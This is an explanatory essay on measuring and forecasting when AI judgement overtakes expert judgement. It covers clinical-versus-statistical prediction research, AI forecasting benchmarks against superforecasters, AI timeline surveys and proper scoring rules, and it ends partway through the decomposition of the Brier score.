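# When AI judgement becomes better than expert judgement: defining, measuring and forecasting the crossover

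## What is being compared, and where the comparison began

A crossover in judgement is the date from which an AI system's judgements in some field are more accurate than those of human experts. A judgement here means a probability, a diagnosis or some other assessment that a person or a machine makes under uncertainty, and that somebody can later score against the facts. A parole board makes a judgement when it expects a prisoner to reoffend, as does a pathologist who reads a biopsy as malignant or an analyst who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 20%.

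Choices about values fall outside this definition, although people often run the two together. In 1974 the Denver police chief wanted to replace the force's handgun ammunition with hollow-point bullets, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others fought the change. Each side argued for its bullet and found ballistics experts to back it. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recounts how the researchers Hammond and Adelman untangled the dispute. They asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet: its power to stop a person from shooting back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Then they had the ballistics experts rate the bullets on each point. Those ratings can be wrong, and evidence can show it. How far an officer's safety should count against a bystander's is another matter. No later outcome settles it, so there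 is nothing against which to score an expert or an AI. (The policymakers never did agree on the weights. Hammond and Adelman counted the three points equally, and the city adopted the bullet they arrived at.)

### Clinicians against formulas

Researchers were comparing experts with mechanical rules decades before they could compare experts with AI. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl (1996) knew of, a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, the sentence, age and earlier offences, and simply counted those that experts considered favourable. Prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts made their own predictions.

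The psychologist Paul Meehl later reported the hit rates in a book that Pollock quotes at length in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Two psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted that a parolee would succeed, compared with 76% for the tally. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists also left some cases as doubtful, while the tally produced a prediction for every case.

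Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gave the dispute its name. In "clinical" prediction, a person considers the evidence and reaches a conclusion in their head, while in "statistical" prediction, an equation or a table turns the evidence into a number. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strict the criteria for including them were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception, a 1953 study, contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Nearly all the studies predicted one of only three outcomes (success in training, relapse into crime, or recovery from psychosis), and Meehl did not think they yet supported a general law.

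In one of these studies, a clerk at the University of Minnesota in 1939 predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus an interviewer's notes, further test scores, an eight-page form filled out by the student, and their own interview with the student. The extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage. For women, their predictions correlated .69 with the actual grades, compared with .70 for the clerk's. For men, the figures were .35 and .45.

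In 1996, Grove and Meehl summarised a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) comparing formulas with clinicians. Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. No study gave the formula more information than the clinician, and most gave it less. A difference counted only if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that rule, the 1996 summary found that 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly even. The 2000 report gives ranges because the split depends on the method of analysis. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The 1996 tally matches the ends of these ranges that are most favourable to formulas.

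Grove and Meehl looked for a field or profession in which clinicians reliably won and found none. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, and training and experience made little or no difference. About half of the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl favoured the formula in these cases because it was cheaper, which is a sensible reason to use it but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

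### Why crude formulas do so well

The formulas in these studies were mostly linear models. A linear model gives each piece of evidence a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A statistician normally picks the weights that best fit a set of past cases, and Dawes calls the result a "proper" model. He found that the weights hardly matter. He and a colleague, Corrigan, tried equal weights. They then tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only the direction of each variable (higher test scores had to count in a student's favour, for instance). They also built a model of each judge, using the weights that best reproduced the judge's past answers. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

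| Task | Human judges (average) | Model of the judge | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
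| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in all five tasks, partly because quite different weights put cases in much the same order as long as every weight has the right sign. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated variables, each with a variance of 1, and one person scores cases by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The two scores have a covariance of 4 and each has a variance of 5, so they correlate at 4/5, or .80. Fitted weights are also unstable in small samples. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights on new cases.

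The column for models of the judges is surprising because a model that copies an expert's habits predicted better than the expert did. The usual explanation was that the model applies the expert's policy consistently, while the expert might judge the same file differently on different days. Dawes accepted that inconsistency makes predictions worse, but pointed out that random weights did about as well as the judges' own, so there was little special insight in the judges' policies.

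The size of the gap at Oregon is uncertain. The .19 for the admissions committee comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years. The figure also leaves out the applicants the committee rated lowest, who were never admitted, and this tends to lower the correlation for whatever the committee's ratings measured. The direction of the result holds across the other tasks, where this problem does not arise in the same way.

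### What the formulas left to people

None of this put experts out of work, and resistance was only part of the reason. Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear model to select applicants, all of them only for a first screening. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. In 1986, Meehl listed fear of losing work and injured professional pride among the causes of the resistance.

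But the formulas were also limited, because each did one narrow task and needed its evidence as numbers. Somebody had to decide that school rank mattered, look it up and type it in. Dawes was explicit that this person was an expert, and he thought experts excelled at choosing and coding evidence. His best example is a 1972 study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom had died. Doctors looked at biopsies, coded a number of features, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients had lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a regression model combined them.

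On that account, the formula replaced the last step of an expert's work and depended on all the earlier ones. A formula for parole decisions also could not be used to assess a biopsy. Most questions that a government or a hospital faces had no formula because nobody had collected a few hundred similar cases with known outcomes, which is impossible for a question that comes up only once.

### What language models changed

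Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, take over part of the work that Dawes left to experts, and they need no coded inputs. According to a September 2026 report in the Hindustan Times, older computer forecasts were confined to narrow fields such as the weather, while the new systems use general-purpose language models that read the news and interpret data much as a human forecaster does, but faster and more widely. The same system can take questions about both elections and oil prices.

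*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives examples of an AI forecasting system working directly from documents. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a stake in how well they do, though a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDF files. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. In Meehl's day, a person would have had to turn such documents into numbers before any formula could use them. The systems still fail where people do not. They cannot handle some web pages, and de Neufville reports that they sometimes misapply probability or rely too much on their own reasoning.

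Seventy years of evidence that simple formulas match experts gives some reason to think that experts can be beaten, but very little reason to think that a language model in particular will beat them. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if it gave precisely reproducible predictions. A language model can give two different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and nobody can write down how much each piece of evidence counts in its answer, as one can for a linear formula. In both respects it is closer to a clinician than to a formula, so new tests are needed to find out whether it beats experts.

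### Forecasting as the testing ground

Most of the fresh tests are in forecasting, because neither side can have seen the outcome of a future event. A forecaster states a probability, say 7%, that an event will happen by a certain date. When the date arrives, the organisers resolve the question, meaning they settle it as yes or no based on the recorded outcome. This requires exact wording. For example, "Will colds fall by half by 2040?" could mean half as many colds or half as many people who catch one.

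A single resolved question shows very little about a forecaster's skill. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 7% chance and one who gave it a 30% chance both expected that result. Only a long run of questions can show which of them is the better forecaster, so researchers hold forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same large set of questions and receive a score.

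The best-known human benchmark, the superforecasters, came out of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers to take part. After each year, the project took roughly the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whatever their credentials, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together for the next year. Meehl had worried in 1954 that a clinician who looked good in one study might be only "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a mediocre group, and had called for studies over time to find out, which a multi-year tournament provides. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015, as the Hindustan Times recounts, that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters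 could 60 days ahead.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, provides two other human standards. Its Community Prediction combines the forecasts of everyone who answers a question, and its Pro Forecasters are people it selects for their track record and pays. Prediction markets such as Kalshi also produce a probability from a crowd. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% chance. Traders who think the price is wrong can bet against it, but their profits are not a clean measure of accuracy. A machine that scans hundreds of small markets a week can profit from mistakes that an equally good human forecaster has no time to find.

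On the AI side, the forecaster is often a language model inside a scaffold, software that takes it through the research, has it forecast several times or in several parts, and combines the results. Combining repeated forecasts evens out some of the inconsistency that Dawes saw in human judges. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test of one such system, from the company FutureSearch, on the question about colds. Within two minutes the scaffold had started three subagents, additional AI workers that each took a share of the research, and they had read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, the system answered 7%, with 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. The three forecasts agree closely, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right.

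Evidence from 2026 on questions that have already resolved is mixed. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, which de Neufville describes as "statistically indistinguishable". At about the same time, the Pro Forecasters on Metaculus still seemed to be narrowly ahead of AI. Astral Codex Ten extended the platform's trend line, added an allowance for scaffolds, and put the best AI systems at about 31 points and the professionals at 36. The two comparisons did not use the same people or the same questions.

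## Turning "better than an expert" into a question that can be settled

Nobody can check the claim "AI is now a better forecaster than the experts" until somebody says which AI, which experts and which questions.

A claim that both sides could agree to settle might read like this:

> By the end of 2027, a forecasting system that its developer has named in advance will have a lower Brier score than the median forecast of 16 superforecasters. An outside body will write the test's 500 yes-or-no questions about international politics. Both sides will get each question on the same day and have 48 hours to answer it once. They may search the web but not look at market prices. After allowing for chance, the system will lead by at least 0.005, and it will do so again on 500 new questions six months later.

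The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. The details of the claim are a matter of taste. Someone else might want 200 questions, a week to answer them, or questions about company earnings. But somebody has to fix the details beforehand, because anyone who leaves one open can choose it after seeing the results.

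### The system and its attempts

"The AI system" has to include every step between the question and the final probability, including any statistical correction at the end. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes a test on 177 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. A language model beat the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952, but only after Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities using a formula fitted to earlier results. Without this correction, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

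Nobody had corrected the crowd's forecasts in the same way. It may be reasonable to count the correction as part of the system, since a user would receive the corrected number. In that case the crowd should get one too, or the claim should say that it compares a corrected machine with an uncorrected crowd. (The researcher Halawi also tried a different set of questions, informally, and the result did not hold up.)

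The number of attempts also matters. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so its commercial interest is opposite to Preseen's. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who pointed out that, with enough evaluations, some AI would eventually beat the human mark by chance. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the humans, and each has a 5% chance of coming out ahead through luck. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one would come out ahead would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would be lower because systems that answer the same questions tend to be right and wrong together, but it would still be well above 5% unless the systems were near-copies of each other. Naming one system in advance avoids the problem, as does retesting the winner on new questions.

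### The questions and the conditions

ForecastBench has two types of question, and an AI can do much better against humans on one than on the other. "Dataset questions" come from data series such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures, while "market questions" come from public forecasting platforms and are mostly about news events. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters were well ahead on market questions in April 2026, with a Brier score of roughly 0.039 to the best AI's 0.059. The claims that AI had caught up came from a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks newly entered systems only on dataset questions.

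Good Judgment thinks the market questions are closer to what its clients ask, though it admits that some of them are much like dataset questions. On the main leaderboard, the organisers average the two types with equal weight. That is a sensible default, but when an AI leads on one type and trails on the other, the winner depends on the weights. Anyone making a claim about "forecasting" therefore has to specify the mixture of questions.

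The question must also specify what information each side may use. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that some models on ForecastBench answer market questions without seeing the market forecast, while those in the tournament are given the current one. Some models then copy it. Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it had been shown. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market forecast. Someone who only wants an accurate probability may not mind, but a copied forecast can't show that the model forecasts better than the people who produced the original.

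The humans had different handicaps. Superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions in a single round in mid-2024, and Good Judgment says they had a great many questions and very little time. The company also complains that developers now know where the answers to the dataset questions come from and can prepare their systems accordingly, while the superforecasters answered without such preparation.

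Giving both sides the same number of hours would not quite make them equal either, because a system that reads 16 websites in two minutes has done what would take a person a morning. The rule could instead fix the cost per forecast, which would test value for money, or let each side work as it normally would, which would test what a customer would get. Either is fine if the person making the claim states which one they used.

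### The margin and the date

When scores are close, testers need a margin, meaning the smallest difference that would matter, especially if they are claiming parity (equal accuracy). Finding no statistically significant difference between two forecasters doesn't establish parity, though people often treat it as if it does, because a test on ten questions would find none between almost any two forecasters. To establish parity, testers have to set the margin first and then show that the real difference is probably smaller.

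With a margin of 0.005, the two sides are equal for practical purposes if the data put the AI's lead between −0.002 and 0.003. If the range is −0.02 to 0.03, there were too few questions to tell whether they are equal. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* lists one system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two rounds of ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The post does not treat this or similar results as conclusive evidence that any system equals a superforecaster, and calls for tests on questions about the future.

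The crossover date can mean the first time an AI comes out ahead or the start of a lead that lasts. Good Judgment reports that in March 2026, four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By 13 April, after more questions had resolved, only one of them did. Under the first definition, the other three would have crossed over in March, only to lose their lead within weeks. Good Judgment dismisses the episode as noise. A first crossing is still useful as an early warning, but a ministry considering dismissing its analysts should wait for a lead that lasts.

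Whether an AI keeps its lead also depends on whether the human standard is fixed. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, so its human standard can't improve. If an AI were compared with a new panel each year, it might pull ahead and then fall behind again as the panels learned or got better tools.

### Which humans?

A member of the public is the easiest comparison for AI to beat. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing an update to ForecastBench noticed that nearly all the leading models from six months earlier outperformed the public's median forecast if they had tools. Superforecasters were still ahead of AI well after that. The same benchmark can therefore have two crossovers, and a headline about "humans" could refer to either.

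A typical expert has the right qualifications and ordinary results. Many of the comparisons that Meehl collected used typical experts, and this is often the fairest standard in practice, because a patient usually sees a typical doctor. The best expert is hard to identify from one set of results. If 100 equally good forecasters answer 50 questions each, the top score will owe a lot to luck, and comparing an AI with it would be unfair to the AI. The testers need to choose their best expert on earlier results and then score that person on new questions, which is how the Good Judgment Project arrived at its superforecasters.

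The standard on ForecastBench is the panel median, the middle forecast when several experts answer separately. Good Judgment says an average of around eight superforecasters answer each question. The company would prefer the standard to be a team whose members compare evidence and argue. Its basic service uses at least 16 superforecasters on each question, has some of them challenge the group's reasoning, and updates the forecast as news comes in. Such a team would plausibly do better than eight people working alone and in a hurry, but Good Judgment gives no score for one on ForecastBench's questions, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

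If the comparator is a market price, the testers have to record it at the moment the AI answers, since a price from the next day reflects another day's news. They also can't assume that the price reflects only human judgement, because some traders may be machines.

The last possible comparator is an expert who uses AI. This standard is hard to beat, and it shifts the question somewhat, towards whether the expert can improve on the AI's answer. An AI might be more accurate than an unaided doctor but less accurate than a doctor who has read its answer, in which case the doctor still adds something.

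### Why a panel beats its typical member

Averaging forecasts gives a panel an advantage even if no member is especially good. Suppose three people forecast an event at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.1167. The mean forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09.

This is true of any set of forecasts. Call the forecasts f₁, f₂ and so on, their mean m, and the outcome y. Each person's error, fᵢ − y, can be split into two parts, (fᵢ − m) and (m − y). Squaring the sum of the two parts gives

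(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − m)² + 2(fᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average this over the panel. The middle term vanishes, because the differences between the forecasts and their own mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

where the variance is the average of (fᵢ − m)². In the example it is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or 0.0267, and 0.1167 − 0.0267 = 0.09. The variance can't be negative, so the mean forecast is never worse than the members' average score. The more the members disagree, the bigger the gain.

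The panel's mean forecast does not have to beat every member. Here, the person who said 0.9 did far better than the panel. But suppose three events all happen, and the three people take turns saying 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Each person then has an average squared error of 0.1167, while the panel's error is 0.09 every time. The panel beats all of its members, although none of them has gained any knowledge.

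The equation applies to the mean. ForecastBench uses the median, which has no such guarantee. If three people say 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the event happens, the median has a squared error of 0.81, while the members' squared errors average 0.54. Still, over many questions the median usually brings a similar benefit, and it keeps one person's odd forecast from having much effect.

A second reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that ForecastBench compared one language model's forecast with the median of a crowd's forecasts. Crowds are usually more accurate than their members, so the reader thought it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

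The objection is right about a bare model that answers once, which might lose to a panel and still be better than every person on it. But most of the strongest AI entrants use scaffolds that combine several forecasts, sometimes from different models, so they get some of the benefit a panel gets. Each extra forecast probably helps them less than it helps a panel, because repeated runs of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If every run gives 0.7, the variance is zero and averaging them gains nothing.

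Human panels have the same limit, since their members read the same newspapers. Doubling a panel from eight to 16 would halve the squared error that comes from members' separate mistakes, but would not reduce the error from mistakes they all share. This is a reason to doubt that the larger panels Good Judgment prefers would be much more accurate just because they are larger.

The fair comparison depends on its purpose. A psychologist who wants to know whether a machine reasons better than a person should compare one person's forecast with one forecast from the machine. A government that wants the best forecast should compare the best available panel with the best available system, however many forecasts the system makes internally. Running a model 20 times costs much less than hiring 20 superforecasters, and the government has no reason to ignore that advantage.

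### Reporting who the humans were

Readers can argue about whether a comparison was fair only if they know who took part in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers should report tests of their models in chemistry and biology, covers human baselines, which are the scores of people who took the same test. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also report the people's results, the test conditions (such as which resources people could use) and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

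The standard also lets a developer report the human average without justification, but the developer must justify any other summary figure unless it is the same measure as the one given for the AI. For example, a developer who compared a model's average score with the lowest human score would have to say why. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why one would have been inappropriate or impractical, and offer another reference point, such as experts' judgement of what a given score means.

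*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 against the standard and found that the companies' practice differed noticeably from its criteria. It suggested that developers could improve a good deal by copying one another's best practices. The sample is small and the check covered the whole standard, so it shows little about how often human baselines in particular fall short. Still, the findings suggest that readers shouldn't take the term "expert baseline" in a company's report on trust.

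### How wording moves the date

Forecasts of when AI will overtake people have the same problem as tests of whether it has done so. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will outperform humans, using two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In both cases, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it, and to ignore jobs where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

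*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of their doing every occupation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, which should put them close together. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers also expected the automation of all occupations to come much later than that of all tasks, and gave a 50% chance of all occupations being automated within 122 years.

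In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants answered the question about tasks (1,714 answers) and others answered the one about occupations (774), so the difference between the results doesn't show that researchers contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions, and a difference of decades must come mostly from what they were asked.

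Grace and colleagues don't know which part of the wording caused the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made full automation seem further off. People may also have been more likely to think of physical work when they read "occupations" than when they read "tasks". Some may have estimated when employers *would* automate a job, despite the instruction to consider only whether they could.

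The way the question was asked also changed the forecasts, even when the definition stayed the same. AI Impacts gave half of the participants a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. For machines doing every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same effect in the raw answers. The median answer was 20 years when people were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, but only 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

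*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reports that, across the surveys, asking for probabilities instead of years moved the predicted date by about 20 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by more than 60. The post concludes that AI researchers don't seem to be answering from one consistent picture of the future. That seems a fair description of the group, so no single year from these surveys deserves much weight.

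Adamczewski tried to deal with the gap by pooling the two questions, which gave a 50% chance by 2073. He also combined individual answers using the median instead of the mean, so the pooling is not the only reason for the new date. He preferred to give a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling stops people from picking the more convenient question, and he found that the earlier date, for tasks, had been reported far more widely than the later one. But it also averages over a disagreement that nobody has explained, so it is more informative to give both dates with their definitions.

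The gap remained in the next survey, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that both dates had moved earlier, to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, which are 56 years apart.

Neither date is a forecast of when AI will judge better than experts in any particular field. "Every task" includes wiring a house, so the milestone arrives only when machines have mastered the hardest task. A person can, without contradiction, expect AI to forecast elections better than anyone by 2028 and high-level machine intelligence to arrive in 2060.

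The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a narrower definition with the institute's own panel of AI experts and superforecasters. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by how people performed in 2025. The system must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human work.

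Several of these conditions are easier to meet than those of AI Impacts. Physical work doesn't count, the system only has to do nine-tenths of the tasks, and it can cost more than a person. Others are harder, since the product has to be on sale, not just possible to build. Fixing human performance at its 2025 level is a good idea because it keeps the target from moving as people start to work with AI.

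The institute chose to settle the question by vote, and will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it has. A vote avoids years of testing in hundreds of occupations, but it records when the panel is persuaded, which could be before or after the systems meet the definition.

In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The "if" is easy to lose when people quote these years. An 80% chance that it happens at all, and a 50% chance of its happening by 2050 if it does, make a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' figures also include a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, so the date at which the overall chance reaches 50% is somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

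The table sets these dates beside the answers to two narrower questions that the institute put to its panel.

| What AI has to do | Who answered, and when | Median year, or year of a 50% chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Superforecasters; experts (published February 2026) | 2028; 2030 | Good Judgment |
| Complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80% success | Superforecasters; experts (spring 2026) | 2028; 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
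| Outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters; experts (spring 2026) | 2047; 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers (2023) | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers (2023) | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |

The superforecasters on the panel expected AI to beat their own benchmark score 19 years before it beat professionals in general. According to Good Judgment, many of those who expected an early win on ForecastBench thought it wouldn't mean much, because so many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data. One superforecaster thought winning would be harder than others expected, writing that beating the superforecaster median was a far higher bar than being competitive. The last bit of improvement would be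 very hard, in this person's view, because it requires knowing when not to be confident across many odd types of question.

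## How probability judgements are scored

Counting correct answers gives forecasters no credit for knowing when to be unsure. To mark a probability right or wrong, testers have to treat anything above 50% as a yes and anything below as a no. Forecasts of 51% and 99% on the same event then always get the same score.

The percentage of correct answers also fails to measure most of the skill in forecasting unlikely events. If none of 50 governments has more than a 40% chance of falling this year, "no" is the best answer for all of them. A forecaster who can tell the governments at 40% from those at 2% will therefore get the same percentage correct as someone who answers "no" every time.

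### Scores that favour honest forecasts

The Brier score needs no rounding. With f for the forecast probability and o for the outcome (1 or 0), the formula is

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Another version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no". As scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* points out, this doubles the score, so figures from two papers may not be on the same scale.)

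The plain distance between f and o would be simpler, but it gives forecasters a reason to lie. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a post for the Forecasting Research Institute, show why. If an event has probability p and a forecaster reports f, the expected absolute error is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + f(1 − 2p)

The expected error is a straight line in f, so the best report is always at one end. When p is above one half, the forecaster does best by reporting 100%. Somebody who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

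The expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. The person who believes 70% now expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters expect to do at least as well by reporting what they believe as by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other report.

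The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gave the correct outcome 100% scores 0, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, reverses the sign so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. The table also reverses the sign, and it uses natural logarithms.

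| Forecast for an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, the Brier score penalises a forecast of 0.1% only slightly more than a forecast of 1%, while the logarithmic score penalises it 1.5 times as heavily. The penalty for the 0.1% forecast is about four times that for a 50% forecast under the Brier score, and about ten times under the logarithmic score.

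The choice of score can change whether an AI or an expert comes out ahead. Suppose 100 questions are each about a different rare disaster, and one of the disasters happens. An AI gave each disaster a probability of 0.1%, and an expert gave each 3%. Lower is better on both scores used here. The AI has the better Brier score, 0.0100 to 0.0103, but the expert has the better logarithmic penalty, 0.065 to 0.070. Both scores are proper, so a forecaster who said 1% every time would have beaten both the AI and the expert on either score, but proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently.

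Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because it particularly wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Accuracy in these ranges matters because an insurer who confuses a 1% risk with a 0.1% risk will set the premium wrong by a factor of ten. But one blunder, such as misreading a deadline, can undo months of good forecasts. Some bot makers guard against this by limiting how extreme a forecast can be. In Metaculus's survey after its autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winners did so.

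A proper score gives forecasters their best average score when they report the probabilities they actually believe, but a forecaster who wants to come first may do better by misreporting them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who is forecasting American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. The best way for that forecaster to top the leaderboard may be to pick a winner and base every other forecast on that guess.

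Suppose 20 questions all depend on the same toss-up election. An honest forecaster who answers 50% to each will get a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins (lower is better). A gambler who answers every question as if one candidate were certain to win will score either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5 and is much worse. But the gambler has a 50% chance of beating every honest forecaster, however many there are. A system at the top of a leaderboard may have got there this way, so testers should check it again on questions that don't depend on the same event.

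### What goes into a Brier score

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score with different strengths. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To work out the terms, the analyst puts all the forecasts of 20% in one group, all the forecasts of 30% in another, and so on. Call the forecast in a group f, the share of that group's events that happened s, and the share of all the events that happened b. Then

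- calibration error is the average of (f − s)²
- resolution is the average of (s − b)²
- uncertainty is b(1 − b)

with each group counting in proportion to its size.

Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% probability on 50 questions, and 15 of those events (30%) happened. This group's calibration error is (0.2 − 0.3)², or 0.01. If half of the events across all the forecaster's questions happened, the group's resolution is (0.3 − 0.5)², or 0.04.

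Murphy's "resolution" measures how well the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups with different outcomes, and more is better. It is unrelated to resolving a question, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call it "discrimination" to avoid confusion. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance, when half of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and so scores 0.25.

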